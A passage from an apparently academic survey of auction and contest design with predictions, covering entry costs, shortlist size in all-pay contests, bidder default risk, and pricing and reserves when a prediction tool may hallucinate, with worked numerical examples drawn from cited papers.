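The model leaves out the cost of taking part. Suppose the seller in the three-bidder example must spend c on each admitted bidder, perhaps to show them the property or answer their questions. The seller earns more by admitting two bidders than three if c exceeds h/5 − h²/30, and admitting two creates more welfare if c exceeds h/20 + h²/30. At an accuracy of 0.8, these thresholds are 0.039 and 0.011. When the cost lies between them, the seller will admit the third bidder even though this lowers welfare, because much of the revenue the third bidder adds comes from the other bidders' gains.

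If the bidders pay the cost themselves, they may stay away. Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, study identical potential bidders who must each spend c to learn their value and make a bid. If the pool is too large for everyone to enter without an expected loss, each potential bidder enters with the probability that makes the expected profit from entering zero. Because bidders gain nothing on average, expected revenue equals the winner's expected value minus everyone's entry costs, so the seller ultimately bears those costs.

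With uniform values and an entry cost of 0.1, entry is worthwhile for two bidders, who would each expect to gain 1/6 before costs, but not for three, who would each expect 1/12. If there are ten potential bidders, Levin and Smith's zero-profit condition implies that each enters with a probability of about 0.28. On average 2.8 bidders enter, but about 4% of the time nobody does, and about 15% of the time only one enters and pays nothing for the item. Expected revenue is 0.404. If the seller first cuts the pool to three potential bidders, each enters with a probability of 0.91 and expected revenue rises to 0.452.

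Levin and Smith prove that cutting an oversized pool of potential bidders helps both the seller and society if the seller uses the best auction rules. The best size is the number who can all enter without expecting a loss, but the seller may then need an entry fee to collect the gain. With two potential bidders in the example, revenue is 0.467 with a fee and 1/3 without one. They expect the case for limiting entry to be strongest for complex or unusual items that are costly to evaluate.

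This is a good argument for a shorter list, but it does not require a prediction, because the potential bidders are identical before they enter and the seller could cut the pool by lottery. The seller also has no reason to discourage entry with a reserve price when values are private and independent. McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, had already found that when entry is costly, a seller should not set a reserve above their own value for the item. But if the item is worth the same to everyone, a second entrant adds to the costs without adding to the value, and Levin and Smith find that free entry then attracts too many bidders.

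Bidders who know something about their own value also screen themselves. In models like the one in *Selective entry*, each potential bidder receives a private signal of their value and pays to enter only if the signal is high enough. When that signal is accurate, the entry cost already keeps out many of the bidders a predictor would reject. A prediction is more useful when it gives the seller information about the bidders' values that the bidders don't yet have.

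### Choosing finalists for an expensive sale

Sellers of power plants and whole companies often choose finalists in a preliminary round. *Indicative bidding and a theory of two-stage auctions* (Ye, 2007) describes sales in which many firms submit non-binding bids and the seller's bank invites perhaps five to ten of them to inspect the asset. Inspection can cost each firm millions of dollars. Central Maine Power sold generating plants for $846 million after such a round.

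Ye finds that non-binding bids do not reliably pick the best finalists. A small change in a non-binding bid matters only to a firm on the borderline of getting in. Firms will therefore bid in the order of their true estimates only if a borderline place is worth exactly the cost of inspection, whatever the firm's estimate, which is almost never the case. A firm that expects to profit from a borderline place has a reason to exaggerate, and one that expects to lose has a reason to understate. Making firms pay for a place in the final can restore the right order under certain conditions. Predictions based on firms' past purchases would be another way to rank them without relying on non-binding bids, although prediction errors would let in some of the wrong finalists.

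The best number of finalists depends on the cost of inspection. Ye simulated a sale with 100 candidates, each of whom knows one part of their value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Inspection reveals the other part, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The seller ranks the candidates correctly on the first part and charges for places among the finalists. As the inspection cost rises from 0.01% to 1% of the highest possible value, the best number of finalists falls from 11 to 5. At the higher cost, keeping 11 finalists would reduce revenue by about 5%. At the lower cost, the seller earns almost exactly as much with 8 finalists as with 11.

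Predicted value may also be the wrong basis for ranking bidders. In *Efficient and Optimal Mechanisms with Private Information*, bidders differ in how much it costs them to learn their values, and the seller should admit those with the lowest costs first. The most efficient number of entrants maximises total surplus, while the most profitable number maximises surplus adjusted for information rent. Lu and Ye (2017), in *Optimal Two-stage Auctions with Costly Information Acquisition*, derive a similar rule for bidders who start with private estimates of their values. To maximise revenue, the seller should admit the group with the highest expected virtual surplus after entry costs. A seller following either rule needs to know about costs as well as values.

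### Bidders who may default

Sun and colleagues mention that governments prescreen bidders for spectrum licences and large construction contracts to reduce the risk that the winner will default. Their model has no defaults, so only a bidder's value matters. If some bidders are unreliable, the highest bidder may not be the best one to sell to.

Excluding bidders who might default can lower revenue, because an unreliable bidder who loses can still push up the price. Suppose three bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each has a 20% chance of being unable to pay, regardless of their value. They do not foresee this, so they bid as usual. If an unreliable bidder wins a second-price auction, the seller receives nothing and loses a further D. Admitting everyone earns the seller 0.4 − 0.2D on average. Excluding unreliable bidders with a perfect test prevents every default but reduces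 competition, so average revenue is 0.384. Exclusion is more profitable only if D is more than 0.08, which is 16% of the average price of 0.5 when everyone is admitted.

An imperfect test is worth using only if the loss D is much larger. If the test wrongly rejects 10% of reliable bidders and wrongly accepts 10% of unreliable ones, the seller earns about 0.336 − 0.027D, and D must exceed 0.37, or about three-quarters of the average price. A road authority left with a half-built bridge may well lose that much, but a seller who can put the item up for sale again probably would not.

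### Qualifying suppliers before or after the bidding

Buyers of parts face a similar risk. Zhang, Chen and Katok (2021), in *Now or Later?*, cite the faulty Takata air bags that led carmakers to recall more than 39 million vehicles in the United States. They study a buyer with an incumbent supplier that is known to be qualified and several new suppliers that may not be. The suppliers compete in an open auction in which the price falls until only one remains. The buyer will award the contract only to a qualified supplier, and needs site visits and product tests to find out whether a new one qualifies.

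Buyers usually check the new suppliers first and let only the qualified ones bid. They could instead let everyone bid and then check suppliers in order of price until one passes. If there are ten new suppliers and each has an 80% chance of passing, checking first takes ten inspections, while checking afterwards takes about 1.25 on average, or fewer if the incumbent's price is low enough to win.

Checking later makes the bidding less aggressive, because a supplier can lose the auction and still win the contract if every lower bidder fails inspection. Zhang and colleagues find that new suppliers are willing to bid down to their costs while the incumbent is still in the auction, but stop above their costs once the incumbent drops out. Checking later is cheaper overall when inspections are expensive, when there are many new suppliers, or when each is likely to pass. In their numerical tests,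 a buyer who picked the cheaper of the two methods got most of the savings that the optimal mechanism offered over always checking first.

A buyer could use predictions of which suppliers will pass inspection to filter them before the auction, then inspect afterwards. The remaining suppliers would be more likely to pass, which favours inspecting after the auction, but there would be fewer of them, which favours inspecting before it.

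## Choosing the size of a shortlist in a contest

Many contests begin with a shortlist. Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, interviews about 7% of its applicants, and those interviewed compete for funding of up to $500,000. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and studies whether such shortlists make contestants work harder.

Sun and colleagues find that a contest organiser with a sufficiently accurate predictor can raise total effort by excluding some contestants, whereas exclusion never raises the seller's revenue in a first-price or second-price auction. The results differ because losers also exert effort in a contest but pay nothing in these auctions. The model is otherwise the same as in the previous section, with m contestants and n places. A contestant's type is how much they value the prize. It can also represent ability, since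 someone who finds the same work half as hard behaves like someone who values the prize twice as much.

### Why a place on the shortlist raises effort

In the earlier example of three people with uniform types, two places and a perfect predictor, an admitted contestant of type 0.5 has a 33% chance of winning, which is the chance that the other admitted contestant is weaker. In an open contest the chance would be 25%, because both rivals would have to be weaker. Admission raises this contestant's equilibrium effort from 0.083 in the open contest to 0.151.

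In general, an admitted contestant of type v exerts an effort of

σ(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x × h(x | x) dx,

where h(x | x) is the probability density, as seen by an admitted contestant of type x, of the strongest admitted rival also having type x. A little more effort changes the result only when it overtakes a rival of almost the same type, and h measures how likely such a rival is. When the predictor is perfect, h equals its open-contest value divided by the chance that a contestant of type x makes the shortlist. In the example, a contestant of type 0.5 misses the shortlist only if both rivals are stronger, so that chance is 75% and h rises by a third.

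A perfect predictor leaves bids unchanged in a first-price auction. There, a better chance of winning also makes a higher bid more expensive, because the bidder pays it more often. In a contest, a better chance of winning has no such offset, because contestants put in any extra work whether or not they win.

### Two contestants or everyone

Sun and colleagues prove that with a perfect predictor, admitting exactly two contestants maximises both total effort and the expected effort of the best contestant. This holds for any number of applicants and any distribution of types, as long as a suitable equilibrium exists. Admitting a third contestant adds another person's effort, but it lowers everyone's effort and brings in someone weaker on average. They prove that these losses always outweigh the gain.

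If the predictor is uninformative, total effort is highest when everybody competes. Exclusion is then random, so the admitted contestants learn nothing about one another from it. In the uniform example, average effort per person happens to be 1/6 with either two or three contestants, so dropping one of three at random reduces total effort by a third.

An organiser who cares only about the best entry may want to admit only a few contestants, even without a prediction of their types. If types follow F(x) = x⁴, so that most contestants are strong, the organiser does best by admitting four or five at random, however many more apply. If the exponent is above about 5.4, the best number is two.

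For predictors between these extremes, Sun and colleagues compute the best number of contestants to admit numerically. This number never rises as accuracy improves, and it is often either everyone or two. Their largest reported gain is a 31% increase in total effort from admitting two of seven contestants under perfect prediction, with F(x) = x^0.2, where strong contestants are rare. Integrating their formula gives a total effort of 0.417 with two contestants and 0.318 with all seven.

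These results imply that auction formats no longer all earn the same revenue. If the designer picks the best shortlist for each format, an all-pay contest earns at least as much as a first-price or second-price auction, and strictly more when prediction is perfect. In the uniform example, the all-pay contest earns 0.62. An ordinary auction earns 0.50 with three bidders, 0.53 with three bidders and the best reserve price, and 0.60 with four bidders. The contest can earn more than Myerson's optimal auction because that auction is optimal only for a seller who has no information about individual bidders.

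### Who pays for the extra effort

With three uniform contestants, two places and a perfect predictor, the effort formula gives

σ(v) = −2v − 4 ln(1 − v/2),

compared with (2/3)v³ in the open contest. The strongest possible contestant exerts 0.77 instead of 0.67. The table gives the averages at several levels of accuracy, calculated from Sun and colleagues' formulas.

| Contestants admitted | Accuracy | Total effort | Winner's effort | Winner's value | Contestants' total gain |
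|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.315 | 0.717 | 0.285 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.493 | 0.352 | 0.732 | 0.239 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.511 | 0.363 | 0.735 | 0.224 |
| Two | 1 | 0.621 | 0.425 | 0.750 | 0.129 |
| All three | any | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Exclusion raises total effort once accuracy reaches about 0.72. An organiser who uses only the winning entry, such as a client choosing one building design, gains from exclusion once accuracy exceeds about 0.6.

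With perfect prediction, the organiser's extra 0.121 comes entirely from the contestants, whose total gain falls by almost half. The weakest of the three, who is turned away, would have lost anyway and is spared an average effort of 0.033. The winner's effort rises from 0.333 to 0.425, and the runner-up's rises from 0.133 to 0.196, still for no prize. If the organiser can use all the effort, the 0.121 is a transfer from contestants to organiser. If the effort is useless, as in much lobbying, welfare falls from 0.250 to 0.129.

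Screening errors create a second problem because they sometimes keep the strongest contestant off the shortlist. This happens about 7% of the time at an accuracy of 0.75. At an accuracy of 0.7, the organiser loses 0.007 from exclusion and the contestants lose 0.011, because the prize more often goes to someone who values it less.

### When the effort formula breaks down

Like the first-price result, the formula requires an increasing equilibrium, in which all contestants follow the same rule and stronger contestants exert more effort. Sun and colleagues show that one exists if a contestant's "inflated type" never falls as the true type rises. The inflated type is, up to a constant, the true type divided by the chance of making the shortlist. When the predictor is perfect, this condition is also necessary.

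Three contestants with uniformly distributed types satisfy the condition, but four do not. With two places for four people and a perfect predictor, the formula gives a contestant of type 0.75 an effort of 0.435. That contestant would win half the time, for an expected prize value of only 0.375, so they would do better to make no effort. The others would then no longer want to follow the formula either. The problem is milder when the predictor is imperfect, because admission is less informative. With four uniform contestants, an increasing equilibrium exists at any accuracy up to two-thirds.

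For types distributed as F(x) = xᶜ, an increasing equilibrium exists at every accuracy and every shortlist size only if c is at most 1/(m − 2), where m is the number of applicants. The seven-player example with c = 0.2 is at this limit, and an eighth applicant would lower the limit to 1/6, so the condition would fail. An organiser with a large pool of applicants therefore cannot rely on the theorem that a shortlist of two is best.

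This limit undermines some much larger gains in a related model. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the organiser ranks n applicants without error and can divide a fixed budget among several prizes. The paper concludes that a shortlist of two multiplies the highest individual effort by a factor that grows like log n. For total effort, it recommends a longer shortlist, with equal prizes for everyone on it except the last, and reports a gain that grows in proportion to n. In large contests, its best shortlist never exceeds about 31.6% of the applicants.

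Gains of this size are impossible if ability has an upper limit. A contestant can always exert no effort, so in equilibrium nobody expects to lose by taking part. Average total effort therefore cannot exceed what the prize money is worth to the most able possible contestant. A large open contest with a single prize already comes close to that ceiling. The effort behind its best entry is about half the ceiling, so a shortlist could at most double the best effort. The calculations for large n use an effort formula that no longer describes an equilibrium.

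The 2022 paper, which shares three authors with the 2025 one, concluded instead that every contestant works hardest when everybody is admitted, whatever the prizes or the distribution of ability. Its formula for contestants' beliefs assumed that a contestant's own admission carried no information about rivals' abilities. In the three-person example, a shortlisted contestant of type 0.5 would then put the chance of facing a weaker rival at 20%, and contestants who underrate their chances exert less effort. The later formula gives the correct figure, the 33% found above.

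### Announcing the cut-off

Publishing the cut-off score solves the equilibrium problem but also removes the organiser's gain in total effort. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an organiser who ranks applicants by ability, admits the top m and announces the ability of the best person turned away. The paper is motivated by generative AI, which makes it very easy to produce code, designs and text for contests. Participation on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and on Freelancer, a marketplace for commissioned work, rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and organisers have to pay to review all the entries.

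Once contestants know the cut-off, they believe that each admitted rival's ability is drawn independently from the part of the distribution above it. Their own ability no longer affects these beliefs, and a unique symmetric equilibrium always exists. Independence also restores revenue equivalence. If effort costs are proportional to effort, a single prize is best, and expected total effort then equals the expected second-highest ability among all applicants, however many the organiser admits.

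In the uniform example with perfect ranking, announcing the cut-off lowers total effort from 0.62 to 0.50, the same as in the open contest, and restores the contestants' total gain to 0.25. An organiser who wants more total effort would rather keep the cut-off secret, but one mainly concerned with the cost of reviewing entries can publish it and cut the list to two without getting less total effort than in the open contest.

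The best single effort still rises. With three applicants whose abilities are uniformly distributed, it averages 0.354, compared with 0.333 in an open contest and 0.425 with a secret cut-off. As the number of applicants grows, the best effort under a shortlist of m approaches m/(2m − 1) times the highest possible ability, which is 2/3 for a shortlist of two, 3/5 for three and close to 1/2 for a very long one. A shortlist of two therefore improves on an open contest by a factor of 4/3 in the limit. This figure is more believable than the factor of log n because it comes from an equilibrium that exists.

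Liu and colleagues prove that two is the best shortlist size when ability is uniformly distributed, for any number of applicants, but they give an example of a small contest in which a longer list does better. Their theorems assume that the organiser observes ability exactly. In simulations, they replaced each observed ability with 60% of the true value plus 40% of a random draw from the same distribution. A shortlist of two still produced a better top entry than an open contest for all three distributions they tried. This error moves every score partway towards a random number, so it is not a hallucination. The simulations also don't cover applicants who inflate the records that the organiser reads.

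### What contestants believe about the predictor

Sun and colleagues assume that contestants know the predictor's accuracy. This matters because the extra effort comes from what contestants infer from being admitted. Suppose the three uniform contestants believe that the predictor is perfect when its accuracy is actually a. Two admitted contestants then exert a total effort of about 0.455 + 0.167a. At an accuracy of 0.5 this is 0.538, which is more than in an open contest, but the same shortlist would produce only 0.432 if the contestants knew the accuracy.

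An organiser with a mediocre predictor therefore has a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. Contestants who believe the exaggeration work too hard, and those who compete repeatedly may notice that their rivals are weaker than expected. The organiser loses when contestants underestimate the predictor. If it is perfect but they think it is useless, two shortlisted contestants exert a total effort of only 0.45, so an organiser whose claims nobody believes should admit all three.

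The organiser can also be mistaken about accuracy. If the organiser believes it is 0.9 when it is 0.6, fixes the shortlist at two, and only then tells contestants the true figure, total effort is 0.461 instead of 0.5. A small error in measuring accuracy matters little near the threshold, because total effort there is almost the same with two contestants as with three.

The assumption of equal accuracy is harder to relax. Suppose the tool is perfect for two established contestants but produces a random number for a newcomer. The newcomer then has a two-thirds chance of admission whatever their ability. A shortlisted established contestant of type 0.5 has a 50% chance of being stronger than their rival if the rival is the newcomer, but only a 33% chance if the rival is the other established contestant. Effort therefore depends on who else is admitted, so a single rule for everyone cannot be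 an equilibrium. Sun and colleagues note that economists have solved such asymmetric contests only in special cases. Tools trained on past performance will often have this problem because they have less information about newcomers.

### Risk and laboratory evidence

The theory also assumes that contestants care only about their average gains. Sun and colleagues leave risk aversion for later work, although everyone who competes in a contest makes a risky investment. Laboratory evidence on a related form of exclusion suggests that the theory's conclusions can depend on this assumption.

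The exclusion principle, a theorem that Baye, Kovenock and de Vries published in 1993, applies to contests in which everyone knows everyone else's valuation of the prize. One very strong contestant can discourage the others so much that the organiser collects more by excluding that contestant. A shortlist based on predictions removes the weakest contestants instead, but in both cases the organiser hopes that a closer contest will increase effort enough to make up for having fewer contestants.

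Fehr and Schmid (2017), in *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, tested the principle with 144 participants, who played 50 rounds in groups of three. The prize was worth 16 to one bidder, 15 to another and either 30 or 51 to the strongest, and a random draw excluded the strongest bidder half the time. In equilibrium, the two weaker bidders should spend 14.53 in total when alone. With the strongest bidder present, total spending should fall to 12.27 if that bidder values the prize at 30, and to 10.51 at 51.

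Spending was close to the prediction when the strongest bidder was absent. At both values, total spending was substantially higher with the strongest bidder than without them, so exclusion lowered revenue. The weaker bidders spent more once the strongest had gone, as the theory predicts, but not enough to make up for the lost revenue. In further sessions with many different valuations, exclusion failed to raise revenue in about 80% of the cases in which the theory predicted it would.

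The reason was that strong bidders preferred safety. They often bid at least as much as the prize was worth to the second-strongest bidder, which made winning almost certain but usually earned them less than the equilibrium strategy would have on average. They did this more often when their advantage was larger. Fehr and Schmid also report that weaker bidders frequently dropped out, and that participants in earlier experiments of this kind tended to bid either very low or very high.

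Stars also seem to discourage their rivals outside the laboratory. Fehr and Schmid cite a 2011 study by Brown, who found that other highly skilled golfers on the professional tour played worse when Tiger Woods took part. In Fehr and Schmid's experiment, the star's overspending more than offset this effect.

These results bear on the likely size of a shortlist, but they do not directly test one that removes the weakest contestants, because contestants in the experiment knew their rivals' exact values and had nothing to infer from admission. A shortlist works partly by making strong contestants fear a close rival. If they already overspend for safety in an open contest, the organiser has less to gain from adding to that fear, and the accuracy at which exclusion starts to benefit the organiser could be higher than the 0.72 in the uniform example.

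## Setting prices and reserves from a prediction

A seller who turns nobody away can still use predictions to set each buyer's price. Lobel and colleagues find the best way to do this in the simplest hallucination model. Their pricing rule is easier to write using h, the probability of a hallucination.

### The best price for one buyer

Suppose a single buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the tool predicts s. At a price p no higher than s, the buyer is certain to buy if the prediction is correct, and buys with probability 1 − p if it is a hallucination. Expected revenue is therefore

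(1 − h)p + hp(1 − p) = p(1 − hp).

At a price above s, a sale is possible only if the tool has hallucinated, so expected revenue is hp(1 − p). The best such price is 1/2, the price the seller would charge without a prediction, and it yields h/4. For prices up to s, expected revenue rises with p until p reaches 1/(2h) and then falls.

When h = 0.8, 1/(2h) is 0.625, and the best rule has three parts:

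- If the prediction is below 0.25, ignore it and charge 0.5. After a prediction of 0.1, for example, charging 0.1 earns 0.092 and charging 0.5 earns 0.2. Even a correct prediction of 0.1 is worth so little that the seller does better to bet on a hallucination.
- If the prediction is between 0.25 and 0.625, charge the prediction.
- If the prediction is above 0.625, charge 0.625. A higher price would earn more when the prediction is correct, but would lose too many sales when it is not.

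The lower threshold is the prediction s at which following it and ignoring it earn the same. This happens when s(1 − hs) = h/4, which gives s = [1 − √(1 − h²)]/(2h). The cap matters only if h is above 1/2, because otherwise 1/(2h) is at least 1.

Averaged over all predictions, this rule earns about 0.270, compared with 0.25 for a seller with no prediction. A seller who always charges the prediction earns 1/2 − h/3, which is 0.233 here. Charging the prediction beats ignoring it only if h is below 0.75. At h = 0.75 the two policies earn the same, so a seller who compared only those two would conclude that the tool was worthless, although the best rule would earn 0.279.

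Charging the posterior mean, the best estimate of the buyer's value, is also a mistake. With h = 0.8, a prediction of 0.4 gives a posterior mean of 0.48. A price of 0.48 loses the sale whenever the prediction is correct and earns 0.200 on average, while a price of 0.4 earns 0.272.

When the only error is measurement noise, the right price is a smooth correction of the prediction, somewhat above a low prediction and somewhat below a high one. Under hallucination, the right price can instead drop suddenly as the prediction rises. In the example, a buyer with a prediction of 0.24 must pay 0.5, and one with a prediction of 0.26 must pay 0.26. A seller who fits a smooth curve through past predictions and values would miss this drop.

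For some populations the rule has a fourth part, in which the seller follows the highest predictions. Lobel and colleagues illustrate this with h = 0.77 and a population in which high values are rare (the density falls linearly from 2 at a value of 0 to 0 at a value of 1). The seller should then charge 1/3 after predictions below about 0.14, follow predictions up to 0.56, charge 0.56 for predictions up to 0.88, and follow predictions again above that. After a prediction of 0.95, charging the cap of 0.56 earns 0.212 on average, while charging 0.95 earns 0.220, nearly all of it from the 23% chance that the prediction is correct. The cap earns less because its advantage is that it allows sales to buyers whose predictions are hallucinations, and in this population few of those buyers would pay even 0.56.

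Lobel and colleagues prove that there are at most four parts if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for uniform and bell-shaped populations. Without that condition, they find a population with five parts. They also consider a tool that hallucinates more often about values that are rare in the population. The seller still ignores, follows or caps each prediction, but the cap now varies with the prediction, and following and capping can alternate.

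A seller who applied Myerson's virtual-value formula mechanically would not find these prices. Suppose h = 0.01 and the prediction is 0.49. The formula gives a virtual value of 2v − 100 below the prediction and 2v − 1 above it, so the seller would set a price of 1/2, where the virtual value first reaches zero. But that price sells only if the prediction is a hallucination, and it earns 0.0025, while a price of 0.49 earns almost 0.49. The formula fails because it requires a smooth distribution, and the posterior has a spike at the prediction. Lobel and colleagues fix this by "ironing", Myerson's method of averaging the virtual value over a range where it would otherwise fall. Most of their technical work is showing that the seller can iron the values below the prediction and those above it almost separately.

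### Why a little noise ruins the rule

So far we have assumed that a correct prediction equals the buyer's value exactly. If it is instead equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low, and the seller charges the predicted value, half of the buyers with informative predictions will refuse to buy. This is true however small the error is, because a buyer who values the item at 0.700 will refuse a price of 0.701.

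The seller loses more from slight noise when the tool is better, because a better tool's predictions are worth following over a wider range. In the uniform example with h = 0.2, the best rule for exact predictions follows every prediction above 0.05 and earns 0.435. With the slightest noise, the same rule earns 0.235, less than the 0.25 available without a tool. With h = 0.8, revenue falls only from 0.270 to 0.254.

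The remedy is a discount. Charging 0.03 too little costs 0.03, while charging 0.001 too much costs the whole sale, so the seller should subtract a small amount wherever the rule says to follow the prediction. The ignore price and the cap need no change, because they do not move with small errors in the prediction. For noise with standard deviation σ and a highest possible value b, Lobel and colleagues suggest a discount of

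τ = σ√(2 ln(b/σ)).

If σ = 0.01 and b = 1, the discount is 0.03, about three standard deviations. Noise then pushes the price above the buyer's value only about once in 800 correct predictions. With h = 0.2, revenue recovers to about 0.41.

The revenue lost by using this discount instead of the ideal price for noisy predictions approaches zero as the noise does. In the paper's calculations with h = 0.3 and three different populations, a discount tuned to the population and the noise level came within 10 to 15% of the ideal revenue. Because of that gap, a seller who knows the noise distribution well may prefer to compute the ideal price directly.

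### A price for unknown reliability

The seller also needs to know h to use this rule. A seller who knows nothing about h can minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what a seller who knew h would earn and what this seller actually earns.

For a given prediction, only the extreme cases of a perfect tool and a useless one matter, because the revenue lost by using a fixed price instead of the best price for each h is largest at h = 0 or h = 1. Revenue from a fixed price is linear in h. Revenue from the best price is the maximum of many such linear functions, so it is convex in h, and so is the gap between the two.

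Take a prediction above 1/2 in the uniform example. If the tool is perfect, charging p instead of s gives up s − p. If the tool is useless, charging p instead of 1/2 gives up 1/4 − p(1 − p). Raising the price reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the seller does best where they are equal. This gives p² = s − 1/4, and the full rule is:

- charge 1/2 if s is at most 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134;
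- charge s if it is between 0.134 and 1/2;
- charge √(s − 1/4) if s is above 1/2.

After a prediction of 0.9, the seller sets a price of 0.81. The cap now rises with the prediction, and the seller never goes back to following the highest predictions because the tool might be useless.

The table compares average revenue in the uniform example. The column for tiny noise applies the best rule for exact predictions without a discount.

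| Probability of hallucination | Ignore predictions | Charge the prediction | Best rule, h known | Same rule, tiny noise | Minimax-regret price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | 0.435 | 0.235 | 0.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.342 | 0.219 | 0.337 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.270 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.208 |

The minimax-regret price earns more than ignoring the tool as long as h is below about 0.84. If the tool is useless, the seller loses a sixth of revenue by using it. Lobel and colleagues also find that a seller who assumes h = 0.5 does reasonably well over the whole range. In the uniform example, this seller charges 1/2 after predictions below 0.134 and otherwise sets a price equal to the prediction. The low threshold is the same as in the minimax rule, but the price has no cap, so revenue falls further, to 0.192, if the tool is useless.

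The table also suggests measuring noise before h. At h = 0.2, knowing h adds only 0.021 to the revenue from the minimax price, while overlooking a small amount of noise reduces revenue by 0.2.

### Reserves for several bidders

With several bidders, the revenue-maximising auction converts each bid into an ironed virtual value that depends on the prediction about that bidder. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, provided it is not negative, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Two bidders who make the same bid can rank differently if their predictions differ, and the payment rule would be hard for sellers to explain.

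Online advertising exchanges more often use a second-price auction with personalised reserves, which set a separate minimum bid for each bidder. In the version Lobel and colleagues study, the seller removes every bidder whose bid is below their reserve and runs a second-price auction among the rest. Reserves can matter even in large markets, because individual auctions may have few bidders. Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, cite auction data in which the median number of bidders was six.

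Setting each bidder's reserve equal to the prediction can earn more than setting it at the best price for that bidder as the only buyer, particularly when hallucinations are uncommon. In an example with uniform values and h = 0.6, the tool predicts 0.95 for Ann and 0.60 for Ben. The one-buyer rule sets Ann's reserve at 0.83 and Ben's at 0.60. If Ann were alone, a price of 0.83 would earn 0.417, compared with 0.409 for a price of 0.95. With both present, revenue is 0.612 if Ann's reserve is 0.83 and 0.627 if it is 0.95.

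The cap raises the probability that Ann meets her reserve from 43% to 50%. When she is the only buyer, the seller earns nothing if she doesn't meet it. When Ben is there too, the seller expects 0.384 from him if Ann drops out, so the seller loses less revenue without her and can set her reserve higher.

Lobel and colleagues therefore remove the cap for the bidders with the highest predictions. The reserve for each of the top k bidders is the higher of that bidder's prediction and the one-buyer price, and the reserve for everyone else is the one-buyer price. They prove that with two bidders and k = 1, this earns at least as much as using the predictions as reserves, for every pair of predictions and every level of h. But keeping the cap on both bidders can earn more when hallucinations are common, so the seller needs an estimate of h to choose k.

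With the best k, this auction typically earned at least 97% of the revenue of the best auction with disclosed predictions. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest where a few bidders had extremely high values. In one such population, a seller who either ignored predictions or used them as reserves, whichever earned more, made as little as 82% of the maximum. Neither policy hedges against the large gain or loss in revenue that can follow from an extreme prediction, depending on whether it is correct.

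These percentages come from computations with two bidders and a few populations. Paes Leme and colleagues mention an earlier theorem that guarantees at least half of the optimal revenue from well-chosen personalised reserves. The theorem requires a monotone hazard rate, meaning that as the price rises, a buyer who has not yet dropped out never becomes less likely to drop out at the next small increase. A prediction that may be exactly right breaks this condition, because the buyer is very likely to drop out just above the prediction and much less likely after that.

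Noise is as damaging here as with one buyer. Without a discount, revenue in the population with extreme values fell to between 56% and 70% of the optimum at the worst level of h, and reducing the noise did not help. With a discount, revenue was at least 90% of the optimum in every case tested. All these results take the predictions as given, but buyers who know that their bids will set their future prices have a reason to bid less.

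### What a seller could do with hidden predictions

The seller could announce any of the prices discussed so far before the buyer responds. The scheme mentioned earlier, in which the seller hides the prediction and takes the buyer's entire gain, works in theory even with a poor tool.

The idea comes from *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988), which shows when a seller can use bidders' private information about one another to earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value. The method depends on offering bidders the right lotteries. Lobel and colleagues adapt this method to one buyer and a prediction.

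Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and h = 0.5. The prediction is then correct with probability 0.75, since a hallucination is right half the time. The seller always hands over the item and asks the buyer to report a value. Leaving out a tiny payment that makes the buyer willing to take part, the charges are:

| Buyer's report | Hidden prediction is 1 | Hidden prediction is 2 |
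|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |

A buyer who values the item at 1 and reports this truthfully expects to pay 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1. A buyer who values it at 2 and reports this truthfully expects to pay 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. If the second buyer instead reports a value of 1, the hidden prediction is still 2 with probability 0.75, so the expected payment is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3 for an item worth 2. Buyers therefore do best by reporting truthfully, and their expected surplus is zero. The seller earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1.25 from the best prices based on disclosed predictions and 1 with no prediction.

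The scheme works for any accuracy above zero, because buyers with different values have different beliefs about what the tool predicts, but the bets get bigger as accuracy falls. With h = 0.9, the same construction would pay the buyer 8 or charge them 12 after a report of 1.

Lobel and colleagues rule out such schemes because buyers have no reason to believe that the seller will apply them honestly. Once the buyer has reported a value of 1, the seller collects 4 by claiming that the prediction was 2 and nothing by admitting that it was 1, and the buyer cannot check the claim. But in the auctions that Lobel and colleagues recommend, the seller cannot expect to gain by misstating a prediction, because the prices are already the most profitable ones for the true predictions. The seller does not need to publish the predictions, as long as it commits to the resulting rules before anyone bids.

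*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) notes an earlier proof that full extraction fails when bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, which caps what the seller can make them pay. Either condition would defeat a scheme that sometimes charges 4 or 5 for an item worth at most 2. The paper adds that full extraction fails if payments may depend only on bids, as they do in most real auctions. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the full-extraction result to economists' assumptions about bidders' beliefs. That result is in doubt when two bidders can hold the same beliefs about others and still value the item differently. With a prediction tool, this could happen if some buyers know that the tool has little data on them.

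Disclosure therefore has a price for the seller, 0.25 in the example, but the seller gives up revenue that was probably never within reach.

### Who gains from personalised prices

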